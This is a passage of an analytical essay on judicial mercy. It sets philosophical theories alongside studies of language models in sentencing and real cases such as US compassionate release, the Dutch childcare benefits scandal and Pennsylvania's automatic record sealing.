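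The legal scholar Dan Markel added an objection about fairness. If everyone is entitled to the same liberties, he argued, it is hard to see how sparing only some offenders respects that entitlement (quoted in Hessick's *Equality and Justice*, 2025, a critical essay in his memory). If a judge had a good reason for leniency connected with the offender's choice or the severity of the crime, Markel would classify it as equity rather than mercy.

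*Mercy in Context* applies his objections to a murderer who faces 50 years in prison and once won a medal for bravery. A shorter sentence because of the medal would treat other murderers unequally. It would also give the murderer less than she deserves, diminish the victim's standing, set aside the results of democratic lawmaking and imply that brave soldiers have a partial licence to kill.

Hessick replies that equal treatment often makes sentences less just, because rules written in advance always omit some facts that bear on the right sentence. This is a good defence of judges who tailor a sentence to what the offender deserves, but it does little to justify a sentence lighter than that, which is what Markel calls mercy.

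### Charity as a reason against full punishment

Tasioulas rejects the idea that desert always has the last word. On the theory of punishment that Tasioulas adopts, courts punish in order to communicate society's condemnation, and desert determines how severe that condemnation should be. But charity, a concern for people in grave misfortune, can also give a judge a reason, and sometimes a decisive one, to impose less. Tasioulas lists four grounds for it:

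- an upbringing that made it very hard to develop a decent character;
- circumstances that made it unusually hard to obey the law at the time;
- a grave misfortune that full punishment would make cruelly worse;
- sincere repentance and reform.

The 20-year-old's illness is a grave misfortune. A judge following Tasioulas first works out that the crime deserves 60 months, then asks whether the full term would be needlessly harsh for this defendant, and imposes 48. English judges have sometimes described their practice in much the same way. In Bernard, the Court of Appeal held that a serious medical condition may allow a court to impose a lower sentence as an act of mercy in exceptional circumstances, but not as a general principle.

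Murphy's third premise still implies that the judge has acted unjustly. Tasioulas answers that the word "unjust" sounds decisive because people usually reserve it for things nobody should do, but they use "cruel" the same way. If a 60-month sentence would be both deserved and to some extent cruel, the judge cannot tell from the words alone which consideration should take priority.

Bell objects that some of these grounds for mercy really concern justice. A woman who kills a violent husband after years of abuse acts with less malice than most killers, so she deserves less punishment. A father who neglected his smoke detectors and lost his family in a fire has already suffered more than any court would make him suffer. Tasioulas agrees that abuse can reduce blame, but thinks a reason for compassion may remain after the court has allowed for that. Nobody inflicted the father's loss on him as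 a punishment. Murphy, too, suspects that it may be incoherent to treat natural suffering as a substitute for punishment.

Bell's objection also applies to the 20-year-old, and whether it succeeds depends on how courts measure desert. Suppose that a healthy offender would deserve 60 months, and that illness makes each month in prison a quarter harder to bear. Then 48 months would be as hard for this defendant as 60 months for someone healthy. If offenders deserve a certain amount of suffering, 48 months is exactly just, and a merciful judge would have to impose a shorter sentence. If they deserve a certain length of imprisonment or degree of condemnation, 48 months is less than this defendant deserves, and the judge has shown mercy.

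Suppose two people robbed a shop together and each deserves 60 months by either measure. If only one has a reason for mercy of the kind Tasioulas lists, showing mercy only to that person makes sense, because the two are equally guilty but differ in something else that matters to the sentence. If both have equally strong reasons, then on Tasioulas's account the judge should normally show mercy to both. Judges have a duty to impose just punishments, and Tasioulas thinks only a duty to be merciful could justify departing from it.

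Offenders have a right to plead for mercy but still have no right to receive it, partly because the judge often has to risk being wrong about whether their remorse or account of their childhood is genuine.

The reasons for justice and mercy may sometimes be impossible to rank, so either a harsher or a more lenient sentence would be reasonable. One robber might then get 48 months from a compassionate judge while the other gets 60 from a different judge. The second robber has received no more than they deserve, and lengthening the first robber's sentence would not help the second. Even so, Tasioulas finds it troubling that someone's liberty depends on which judge hears the case. Legal rules could settle such cases in advance, but some judges would then have to act against their deepest moral convictions.

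### Mercy and the story of a life

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum bases mercy on a full understanding of how a person came to act. Her best-known discussion of mercy is *Equity and Mercy* (1993). According to *Mercy in Context*, she compares the merciful judge's attitude to the empathy people feel when reading a novel. Such a judge considers the offender's whole history, including details the law treats as irrelevant.

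Bell describes a case that shows how much this could add. In 1984 David Woods robbed 77-year-old Juan Placencia and killed him by stabbing him 20 times. Woods's mother had kept the refrigerator locked and rewarded her children with food only when they stole for her. She also let a motorcycle gang into the house, whose members tortured him. The state eventually took him away and moved him through a series of inadequate foster homes. Indiana executed him in 2007.

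Nussbaum accepts that someone with such a history may be fully responsible by the law's standards, but thinks the history still offers some extenuation. Murphy could reply that if it makes Woods less blameworthy, a shorter sentence is simply just. This is less of a problem for Nussbaum than for Tasioulas, because she sees mercy as close to equity and has less need to separate the two. Bell argues instead that Woods deserved severe punishment, but that the state should have been merciful because it was liable to him for what he suffered as a child.

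Nussbaum's view has less clear implications for the sick 20-year-old. Tasioulas criticises her for considering only the facts that help explain a crime, which would include the defendant's youth but not an illness that began afterwards. The summary in *Mercy in Context* is broader and includes present hardship, so the illness could count.

Two equally guilty robbers may have led very different lives, and a judge who knew both stories might reasonably spare only one. The danger is that a robber whose lawyer has time to collect school and hospital records will seem to have had a more complicated life than one whose lawyer doesn't.

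### A gift that nobody can claim

According to Ransome's *Above the sceptred sway*, an act counts as mercy only if the person showing it has no obligation to do so and the recipient has no claim to it. On this view, a judge may give the 20-year-old 48 months, but the defendant could not complain about 60. Nor could the second robber complain when the first gets a shorter sentence, because the mercy is a gift that takes nothing from anyone else.

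This is most convincing when the giver owns what they give away. *Mercy in Context* adapts a case from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Fred discovers that George, his friend and business partner, has been embezzling money, and goes angrily to confront him. He finds George in tears because George's husband has just died. It would be grotesque for Fred to shout about the money, and perhaps he should let the matter go.

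Fred can do that because the loss is partly his own, but a judge trying George would be giving up something that belongs to the public. Alschuler (2020), in *Justice, Mercy, and Equality in Discretionary Criminal Justice Decision Making*, argues that officials are fiduciaries, who hold their powers on other people's behalf, and should almost never reduce a just punishment simply to be merciful. Duff, in *The Intrusion of Mercy*, is more permissive, arguing that a merciful judge steps outside the legal role but sometimes should do so as a citizen, though rarely if the society and its laws are decent.

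H. Scott Hestevold suggests that an offender may deserve any of several penalties, such as any term from 48 to 60 months. Each would be just, so a judge is free to show mercy by choosing a low one. Tasioulas objects that mercy sometimes calls for no punishment at all, so the range would have to extend to zero. If a robber deserved no punishment just as much as 60 months, a court could no longer use the theory to determine what robbers deserve.

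Murphy later treated mercy as a character trait. In the 2019 essay, he argues that merciful people have a kind of humility. They see offenders as human beings, remember how much of their own good behaviour they owe to luck, and try to see the world as the person they are punishing does. He thinks such judges will be more just, because contempt leads people to exaggerate what offenders deserve. Menashe's "lesser mercy" is also a state of mind in which a judge deliberates. Murphy's merciful judge might conclude that 60 months was always too long for the 20-year-old, and would treat the two robbers alike unless they differed in a way that affected desert. This makes mercy compatible with justice, but only because the judge still gives people what they deserve.

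### What formalisation might threaten

Tasioulas has the best reply to the dilemma, because it gives a judge a reason to go below the deserved sentence without pretending that the offender deserves less. But it also makes mercy look less like a gift, since a judge with sufficient grounds normally has to show it. Theories of mercy therefore disagree about which of these features it needs:

- *Attention to the individual*: someone considers this person's circumstances, including any that nobody listed in advance.
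- *Freedom to withhold*: the person who shows mercy could have refused without doing wrong.
- *The motive of concern*: leniency comes from caring about what happens to the offender.
- *Not being owed*: the offender has no right to it.

Tasioulas holds that a judge can have a duty to be merciful even though the offender has no right to mercy. On this view, a judge is not always free to withhold mercy just because the offender is not owed it.

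| View of mercy | Attention to the individual | Freedom to withhold | Motive of concern | Not being owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency that justice requires | Needed, where it affects desert | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Charity (Tasioulas) | Needed | Usually not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Response to a life story (Nussbaum) | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Gift (Ransome) | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
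| Merciful character (Murphy in 2019) | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

If a legislature entitled every seriously ill offender to a 12-month reduction, the 20-year-old would get 48 months without anyone having to feel concern. Someone who thinks justice requires the reduction could be entirely satisfied with that, but someone who thinks of mercy as a gift would say the defendant had received none.

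## Whether an algorithm can show mercy

A computer could easily take 12 months off the sentence of every seriously ill offender. In *The Compassionate Computer*, Dagan and Baron ask how it might also deliver mercy. They note that writers on sentencing have mostly neglected the question because compassion between people seems to be what an algorithm lacks. Some theorists and policymakers reject algorithmic sentencing altogether for that reason. Dagan and Baron's proposal, which they call preliminary, starts by distinguishing two kinds of mercy. Justice mercy is leniency that a full account of justice would require, and pure mercy goes beyond anything justice requires.

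They argue that a deductive algorithm, which follows written rules, can handle justice mercy as long as it comes down to a calculation about proportionality, as with an offender who would suffer unusually badly in prison. Pure mercy is unpredictable and departs from justice, so they think it can enter mainly through an inductive algorithm trained on past cases.

### Forty months as hard as sixty

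Suppose the 20-year-old's illness makes each month in prison 1.5 times as hard as it would be for a healthy person. If *h* is this multiplier, the term that is as severe as 60 ordinary months is

60 ÷ *h* = 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 months

A rule can also deal with an illness that gets worse. If each month is 1.2 times as hard for the first two years and twice as hard after that, the first 24 months count as 28.8 months of a 60-month sentence. The defendant serves the remaining 31.2 at double weight in 15.6 months, for a total of 39.6 months.

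This kind of leniency needs no compassion in the machine. Once a court accepts that offenders deserve a certain amount of hardship, and somebody supplies *h*, the rest is division. Supplying *h* is the difficult part. A doctor who can say only that prison will be between 1.25 and 2 times as hard leaves the court with anything from 48 months down to 30. And if offenders deserve a certain amount of hardship, 40 months is simply what this defendant deserves, as Murphy would point out. (The term "justice mercy" more or less admits this.)

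Remorse is harder to put into such a formula, because a remorseful offender doesn't necessarily find prison any worse, but a designer can still include it in a list of grounds for leniency. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write Chinese court judgments, includes a prompt for checking whether a criminal judgment recognises any such ground, which may be voluntary surrender, confession, remorse, compensation or the victim's forgiveness. The answer for each defendant is true or false. This is a sensible way to catch a model that omits mitigation, but the answer is "true" both for a judgment that discusses a thief's remorse at length and for one that mentions a confession in passing.

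### Fifty spared out of a thousand

As an example of pure mercy, suppose a developer has the records of 1,000 past offenders who all deserved 60 months in prison. Out of mercy, judges gave 50 of them no prison time, and nothing in the records distinguishes those 50 from the other 950. The developer trains a model to predict, with as few errors as possible, whom a judge would spare.

Each offender had a 5 per cent chance of mercy, so the better guess is always that the judge showed none. The model therefore spares nobody and is right about 950 of the 1,000 people. Its predictions include none of the mercy in the data, although nobody decided that the court should be merciless. The developer only asked for the fewest errors, and each act of mercy counted as an exception to an otherwise reliable pattern. Using the judges' average as a benchmark had a similar effect.

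The developer could instead have the program spare 5 per cent of people at random. It would then be lenient as often as the judges were, but on average only 2.5 of the people it spared would be among the 50 the judges spared (0.05 × 50). The other 47.5 would be people the judges had sent to prison. Agreement with the judges would fall to 90.5 per cent, so by the developer's own measure the lottery is worse than showing no mercy at all. If the judges were responding to something about those 50 people, random selection would take no account of it.

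On some theories, granting mercy by lottery isn't quite absurd. If mercy is a gift, as Ransome thinks, the people who lost would have no complaint. Dagan and Baron say their argument holds, at least to some extent, even for theories that let mercy depart from equal treatment. But Ransome's kind of mercy also requires concern for the person, which a random number generator lacks.

Adjusting the training doesn't help either. The developer could penalise a missed act of mercy more than a mistaken one, but the model has no information that distinguishes the offenders, so it must treat them all alike. It spares nobody until the penalty for a missed act of mercy is more than 19 times as large (950 ÷ 50), and then it spares all 1,000. A model trained to predict sentence length by minimising squared error would predict the average, 57 months, for everyone. Each offender would get three months off,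 and the total time in prison would be the same as under the judges, but nobody would be spared.

Real records are usually more informative. For example, 100 of the offenders might have been the only carer for a young child, and judges might have spared 30 of them and 20 of the others prison. The error-minimising model would still spare nobody, because even among the carers, 70 went to prison. If judges had spared more than half of the carers, the model would spare all of them, and anyone who noticed the pattern could write it down as a rule.

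So the inductive half of the proposal is useful only in a narrow range of cases. A deductive rule is enough when mercy follows a simple pattern, and a model cannot learn mercy that follows no recorded pattern. That leaves patterns that are real but too intricate for anyone to state as a rule. A language model might find some of these, since it can read the doctor's letter, the probation report and a note from the defendant's sister. This is the best case for Dagan and Baron's proposal, but whether it works depends on how much of what moved the judges was recorded.

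### Entitlement, favouritism and gaming

If a rule divides the 20-year-old's 60-month sentence by 1.5, the defendant can demand the resulting 40 months. A court that imposed 50 would have made a mistake, and the defendant could appeal. The reduction therefore can't be mercy as a gift, and the same is true of a law that automatically clears old criminal records. The defendant may well prefer the entitlement, which doesn't depend on the judge's mood. Tasioulas thinks mercy is usually a duty anyway, so his view would lose little if a rule covered the clearest cases. The legislature could keep the gift by writing that a court "may" reduce the term, but then somebody, rather than the rule, has to decide when to do so.

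A different problem with learned mercy is that it may copy favouritism. If judges spared defendants who reminded them of their own children, a model trained on their sentences will spare similar defendants, and the developer can't simply delete the favouritism because the data doesn't label it. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) looked for this sort of bias in 16 language models. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online, and asked each model for a sentence. They found bias across the models, most of all on demographic details. Models that came closer to the real sentences tended to be more biased, as one would expect if the real sentences were biased too. Newer models were not significantly fairer than older ones.

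One advantage of a model is that it is easier to test for bias. A court can give it the same case with only the defendant's sex changed and measure the difference, but a judge would notice the repetition. Once an auditor has found a bias, developers can try to correct it for everyone, whereas researchers spotted the racial pattern in the Virginia judges' decisions only years later. However, an audit covers only the details that somebody thinks to change. It also can't establish which differences are favouritism and which are mercy, so if a model is more lenient with defendants who grew up in care, an auditor has to decide whether that is a flaw.

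Defendants might also game a merciful system once they learn what makes it lenient. They can't easily fake a certified illness, but they can fake remorse, and they can use a language model to write a moving apology. Human judges face the same problem, but a lawyer gets only one attempt to persuade a judge. If the lawyer had access to the court's system, they could test 50 versions of the apology beforehand. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 92 per cent.

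Wu (2026) reports that lawyers have begun to use language models to rehearse for juries. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* tests how far defendants' statements sway such models. Wu had a language model write 500 disputed American criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. In one, a woman who stabbed her partner during a fight, after weeks of threats, tells the jury that she is a mother who feared for her child. Wu asked 20 models to play jurors with a range of political views, with and without the defendant's statement.

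The statement made no difference to about 70 to 80 per cent of decisions, and for 15 of the 20 models it made the verdict slightly harsher on average. Wu suggests that jurors may take an emotional appeal as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. This is mildly reassuring about gaming, although lawyers might still find an appeal that works by revising their drafts. But if the woman with the knife was telling the truth, her statement probably would not have helped her and might have led to a harsher verdict.

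### Does the person spared have reason to care?

Even a system that is fair and impossible to game might not be merciful. On most accounts, mercy requires concern for the person, and no one has shown that a program that outputs "40 months" has any. On this objection, if the program shortens a prisoner's sentence, the result is leniency but not mercy, just as it would be if a clerk's typing error let the prisoner out early.

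Part of the reply is that people can supply the concern. The legislators who passed the illness rule may have been thinking of people like this defendant, and a judge may adopt a model's recommendation out of compassion. In the second case the judge is showing mercy, and the model's recommendation only gave the judge an occasion for it. The legislators' concern is more distant, because they never knew that this defendant existed, but it still seems closer to mercy than the typing error does.

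The 20-year-old goes home after 40 months in either case, and may not care what the court felt about it. But when a human judge considers what prison would do to a defendant and chooses leniency, the sentence also expresses the judge's view that the defendant's suffering counts. Some people would value that a good deal, and others would find it patronising.

Someone who cares about the defendant will also keep asking questions after the calculation is finished, and will want to know if the prison closes its hospital wing. A program without that concern will do this only if a designer thought of it. The objection matters less to the person the rule spares, who has already benefited, than to the next defendant, whose trouble isn't on the list. A merciful judge might notice that trouble. If a program could be relied on to notice it too, the remaining complaint would be about what the leniency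 expressed, and I expect many prisoners would give that up for an earlier release.

### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

The best-known evidence on whether models respond to sympathy comes from *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025). Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal from a real war-crimes case before an international tribunal, which other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

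Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, and Posner and Saran remark that most people would not think the students qualified to be judges.

They then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. As Posner and Saran, in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, explain, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. (Another language model, Claude, drafted this summary, and the two researchers edited it lightly.)

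Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on which state's law should apply to a car accident. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer in every case, while the judges did so about half the time. The researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledged that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it provides.

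Posner explained this in an April 2026 lecture by saying that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which leave out much of what moves judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The war-crimes experiment supports his explanation. *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports that the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics. They discussed precedent and policy, although precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions. A model that learned from those opinions would learn to give weight to precedent. This is a problem for inductive mercy, because judges may leave the reasons for their leniency out of the records that a developer would use.

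### Models that do respond to people

Other experiments suggest that the models' formalism depends on the task. Katz and Zamir tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. A merciful judge has to consider both the deserved 60 months and the reason for going lower, and these models tended to disregard one of them.

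Models can take account of a rule's purpose in more ordinary settings. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a rule against wearing shoes in a flat, meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in spotless new shoes breaks the rule as worded but doesn't dirty the floor. People consider both the wording and the purpose in such cases, and earlier studies found that models' judgements correlated very highly with theirs. This correlation is evidence that models can show something like equity, but not that they can show mercy.

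Models also respond to whether someone is a victim. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models to rate the moral character of Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. In one version the classmate gives it back, and in the other she breaks it. Lucia acts the same way in both, but the models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when she was a victim, compared with a human benchmark of 0.5.

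Status had less consistent effects. When employees sued for discrimination, the models awarded roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in the human benchmark. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more than a receptionist who did the same, but the other models that answered showed only small differences. Liu ran each prompt about ten times, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they do show that a model can ignore sympathy in a legal appeal and still react to a broken iPad.

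Wu's simulated jurors were harsher towards defendants with backgrounds opposite to their own and more lenient towards those who resembled them. This difference in background mattered more than the defendant's statement. Wu had told the models to play people with particular backgrounds, so the result may reflect what they have learned about human jurors rather than any partiality of their own. If a court asked a model to imitate merciful people, the model could show the same partiality as well as mercy.

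### Were the judges merciful or biased?

Whether the war-crimes experiment shows that judges are more merciful than the machine depends on how one interprets the judges' sympathy. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, call it "bias". Posner and Saran view it more favourably, suggesting that experienced judges may know when strict adherence to precedent would be unjust.

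The design makes it hard to call the judges merciful, because the appeal concerned a question of law rather than the length of a sentence. A merciful judge accepts that someone is guilty and punishes them less. If a judge decides a legal question differently because the defendant is likeable, sympathy has distorted the law. GPT-4o didn't do this, but we can infer little from that about how it would sentence a sick defendant if it were free to choose between 40 months and 60.

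The experiment also had no neutral defendant. Judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. Some or all of that gap could have come from extra harshness towards the unsympathetic defendant rather than mercy towards the sympathetic one.

The silence in the written reasons is consistent with either mercy or prejudice. Judges who felt mercy but thought the law forbade it would have had a motive to hide it behind precedent, as would judges who were simply prejudiced. The judges also may not have known what influenced them. With only 31 judges, the size of the effect is uncertain, but Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, in particular those with real judges, plausibly show how courts behave.

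The car-accident study gives even less support to the idea that judges depart from the law out of mercy. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the case and varied which party was more sympathetic, but found no evidence that this affected the decisions. In an earlier version, they report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. Those judges may have thought the cap unfair to an injured person, which would be closer to equity. But the extra money would have come from the defendant, so the judges gave up nothing on the court's behalf.

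A better test would use sentencing. Researchers could give judges and current models the same guilty defendant in three versions: one neutral, one with a serious illness and one who went to the judge's old school. Leniency towards only the sick defendant would look like mercy, while leniency towards the schoolmate would look like favouritism. The researchers should also ask for reasons. If a judge gives a lighter sentence and cites the illness, a prosecutor can challenge that reason on appeal. But if the judge is lenient because the defendant resembles a nephew and writes only about precedent, the prosecutor can't challenge the real reason because it isn't in the judgment.

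## What happens to leniency under written rules and targets

Several institutions have put leniency into written rules and applied them to real people, mostly without computers. Their records are better evidence of what happens to leniency under such rules than experiments with invented defendants, which are only suggestive.

### Federal sentencing before and after *Booker*

Until the 1980s, American federal judges had wide discretion, and similar offenders received very different sentences. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, which took effect in 1987 and bound judges. Judges could depart from the recommended range only if they found a factor that the Commission had not adequately considered, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson recounts in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *Fernandez v. United States* (2026).

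The Commission therefore strongly influenced which reasons for leniency survived. In its early guidelines, it described age as "not ordinarily relevant" to a departure but allowed one for an extraordinary physical impairment. A lawyer for the sick 20-year-old would have argued that the illness was extraordinary, and probably would not have mentioned the defendant's youth.

In 2003 Congress made departures harder still by telling appeal courts to review them without deferring to the sentencing judge. In January 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. The share of sentences within the recommended range fell from about 72 per cent in 2004 to about 62 per cent in the year after *Booker*.

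The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker on Federal Sentencing* (2012) found that judges still started from the guidelines and that overall sentence length was fairly stable. But in many districts sentences had come to depend more on which judge imposed them, and differences between regions had grown. Sentences also correlated more strongly with offenders' characteristics, such as race and gender, although the Commission did not suggest that judges were discriminating.

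This looks like the trade-off that both sides of the argument would predict, in which sentences become more lenient but depend more on chance. However, a sentence below the guideline range is not always merciful. Prosecutors request many such sentences to reward defendants who help with other cases. Judges impose others because they think the guideline is too harsh for everyone who commits that offence, which is a view about what offenders deserve.

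The written grounds for departure stayed in the manual after *Booker*, but judges used them less and less. They preferred "variances", which rest on the broad factors in the sentencing statute, such as the defendant's history and characteristics. According to The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data* (2025), courts varied from the guidelines in nearly a third of cases in the first nine months of the 2025 fiscal year. The U.S. Sentencing Commission removed the departures step on 1 November 2025, according to its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025). It intended the change to leave outcomes the same, and judges can still rely on the same facts when they vary from the guidelines.

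So once judges had an open standard, they had little need for a list of approved exceptions. Such a list matters much more when it is the only basis on which they can be lenient.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendment Simplification* (2026) describes a review of 298 offence characteristics that adjust the guideline calculation. The Commission deleted 26 of these because courts seldom applied them. Deleting rarely used provisions is a sensible way to shorten a manual, but it would be a bad way to choose which grounds for mercy to remove, because a ground that helps one prisoner a year may be working as intended.

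### Compassionate release

The 1984 Act also lets a court shorten a sentence that someone is already serving if it finds "extraordinary and compelling reasons". The Commission's examples of such reasons have long included terminal illness, serious medical conditions, decline in old age and the loss of the only relative able to care for a prisoner's child. The statute says that a court "may" reduce the term, so a prisoner who meets a listed ground still has no right to release.

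For more than 30 years, only the Bureau of Prisons could ask a court to use this power, and it rarely did. Jackson's dissent cites an inspector general's finding that staff at the Bureau's central office read the phrase as covering only people who had a year or less to live or could not manage daily activities. The statute contains neither condition. The Bureau widened its criteria in 2013, but Chappell's *Federal Compassionateless Release* reports that only 6 per cent of 5,400 requests succeeded over the next four years, and that 266 prisoners died waiting for an answer.

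In December 2018 Congress let prisoners apply to the courts themselves if the Bureau refused to apply for them or did not respond within 30 days.

| Period | Who could apply to the court | People released or granted a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | The Bureau only | About 24 a year |
| Fiscal year 2019 | Prisoners too, from December 2018 | 145 |
| Fiscal year 2020 | Prisoners too | 1,805 |
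| Fiscal year 2025 | Prisoners too | 394 |

The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Martinson (2022), in *Compassionate Release Grants Vary Without Advisory Board*. The pandemic explains much of the jump in 2020, when many prisoners cited the risk of catching COVID-19. But the standard remained "extraordinary and compelling reasons" throughout, so its wording cannot account for the difference between 24 releases and 394. Who was allowed to apply seems to have mattered a great deal. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compassionate Release Data Report* (2026) shows that prisoners had filed 369 of the 394 motions granted in 2025, and the Bureau 16.

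Courts granted 394 of the 2,795 motions, or 14.1 per cent. The rate was almost the same in the following six months, October 2025 to March 2026, at 125 of 894, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's preliminary *Compassionate Release Data Report* (2026).

Courts apply the same written list of grounds for mercy but grant motions at very different rates. In the 2025 fiscal year, judges in Maryland granted 30 of 95 motions, while judges in Southern Iowa granted none of 81. If each motion in Southern Iowa had independently had the national 14.1 per cent chance of success, the probability of 81 refusals would have been 0.859⁸¹, or less than one in 200,000. Prisoners there may have had weaker cases, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

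Judges also gave reasons that are not on the Commission's list. They cited a prisoner's youth at the time of the offence 19 times, and in five cases they noted that the prisoner nearly met the requirements. A program applying the list would have recorded those five cases as refusals.

In *Rutherford v. United States*, decided on 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court limited the reasons judges can use to grant release. The case concerned a man serving more than 42 years for two armed robberies. At least 32 of those years came from a rule on firearms offences that Congress softened in 2018, but not for people already sentenced. Someone sentenced for the same firearms offences today would face a minimum of 14 years. In 2023 the Commission had listed some unusually long sentences of this kind as a possible reason for release. The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges cannot count the disparity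 between old and new sentences as a reason, because Congress had chosen to leave the old sentences alone. Judges had cited the Commission's new ground 80 times in the 2025 fiscal year, so the ruling may affect up to a fifth of successful motions.

In *Fernandez*, lingering "disquiet" about the main witness led a trial judge to grant compassionate release to a man serving a life sentence for murder. The Supreme Court ruled that doubts about a conviction must be raised under a different statute with much stricter limits, because compassionate release is about "granting mercy rather than righting legal wrongs".

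Murphy would recognise the distinction between justice and mercy here. Releasing an innocent prisoner is justice, and calling it mercy is faintly insulting. But Jackson imagines a prisoner called Paul who finds proof of his innocence too late and cannot show a legal error in his trial, so he has no remedy under the stricter statute. The Crown's prerogative of mercy once filled a similar gap for people who had killed by accident. A legal system that reserves mercy for the guilty needs another reliable way to correct its mistakes.

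### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who pay for registered childcare can receive an allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. During the 2010s the authority demanded a whole year's allowance back from many families who had made small mistakes or could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and many fell deep into debt. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

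People often remember this as an algorithm scandal. An algorithm was involved, but it did not set the size of the debts. That came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents can prove only €1,800 of their own €2,000 share. A proportional rule would cut the allowance by the fraction of the cost that they can't prove:

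€10,000 × (200 ÷ 12,000) ≈ €167

Under the all-or-nothing reading they owed €10,000, or 60 times as much.

The law on allowances also had no hardship clause, so officials who pitied a family had no provision to cite for making an exception when a rule produced an unreasonable result. Parliament added one in 2020. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, but in October 2019 it ruled that the authority could set a proportionate amount. The law had therefore left some room for equity all along. A hardship clause would still have helped, mainly by prompting officials and judges to look for that room.

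From 2013, the authority used a risk-scoring model trained on past applications to select applications for an official to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection regulator found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials checking the applications were not told why a score was high. The authority also stopped allowances without relying on risk scores. In one case from 2014, it stopped the allowances of some 300 families because fraud investigators suspected the childminding agency they used.

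The biased model influenced which families the authority chose, and the all-or-nothing reading determined how much they owed. If the authority had chosen families at random but kept that reading, the burden would have fallen less heavily on people without Dutch nationality, but a family with a €200 gap would still have owed €10,000. If it had kept the model but used the proportional rule, the discrimination would have remained, but the family would have owed €167.

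The encyclical's complaint that automated systems hide exclusion behind apparent neutrality fits the scoring system well. But human officials and judges also read the law harshly, and they kept to that reading for years even though they had consciences and the families could write to them.

### Clearing records without an application

Pennsylvania's experience suggests that written rules can also extend leniency. In 2018 it became the first US state to pass a law for sealing criminal records automatically. The Clean Slate law originally covered minor offences and arrests that led to no conviction. It also covered some misdemeanours, once the person had gone ten years without another serious conviction. Sealing hides a record from most employers and landlords, though the police can still see it. In June 2019 the state began using computers to search its records for eligible cases, and within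 about a year it had sealed the records of more than a million people.

Under the older system, people had to petition a court to have a conviction set aside, and most people who qualify never ask. The law professors J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied Michigan, which then required an application, and found that only 6.5 per cent of eligible people had a conviction set aside within five years of qualifying. Even merciful judges could not help people who never applied.

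If mercy has to be a gift, the leniency that a million people in Pennsylvania received was not mercy, though I doubt that many of them objected to it. The case is strong evidence that a formal rule can produce more leniency than discretion does, at least when the conditions are simple, the state already holds the data and a mistake in someone's favour does little harm.

At first, the rule also denied sealing to anyone with unpaid court fines and fees. This excluded people who were too poor to pay, often because their record made it hard to find work. The computer could not waive the debt for anyone. In 2020 the legislature removed this condition for everyone with a single amendment, though people still had to pay any restitution they owed to victims.

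Compassionate release could borrow part of this design. In the six months to March 2026, courts cited a prisoner's failure to go through the Bureau first as a reason for refusing a motion 136 times. A program could search prison medical records for people who may meet a listed ground and start the paperwork for them, leaving a judge to decide. Prisoners would no longer need to know the procedure exists, and the judge could still consider facts the program had missed.

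### The rule against fettering discretion

Under English law, an official who has been given discretion by Parliament may not "fetter" it by adopting a policy so rigid that the official no longer considers individual cases.

In the leading case, the Ministry of Technology could give firms grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the ministry could have such a policy, and could even call it a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because the ministry had listened to its arguments and had not been persuaded.

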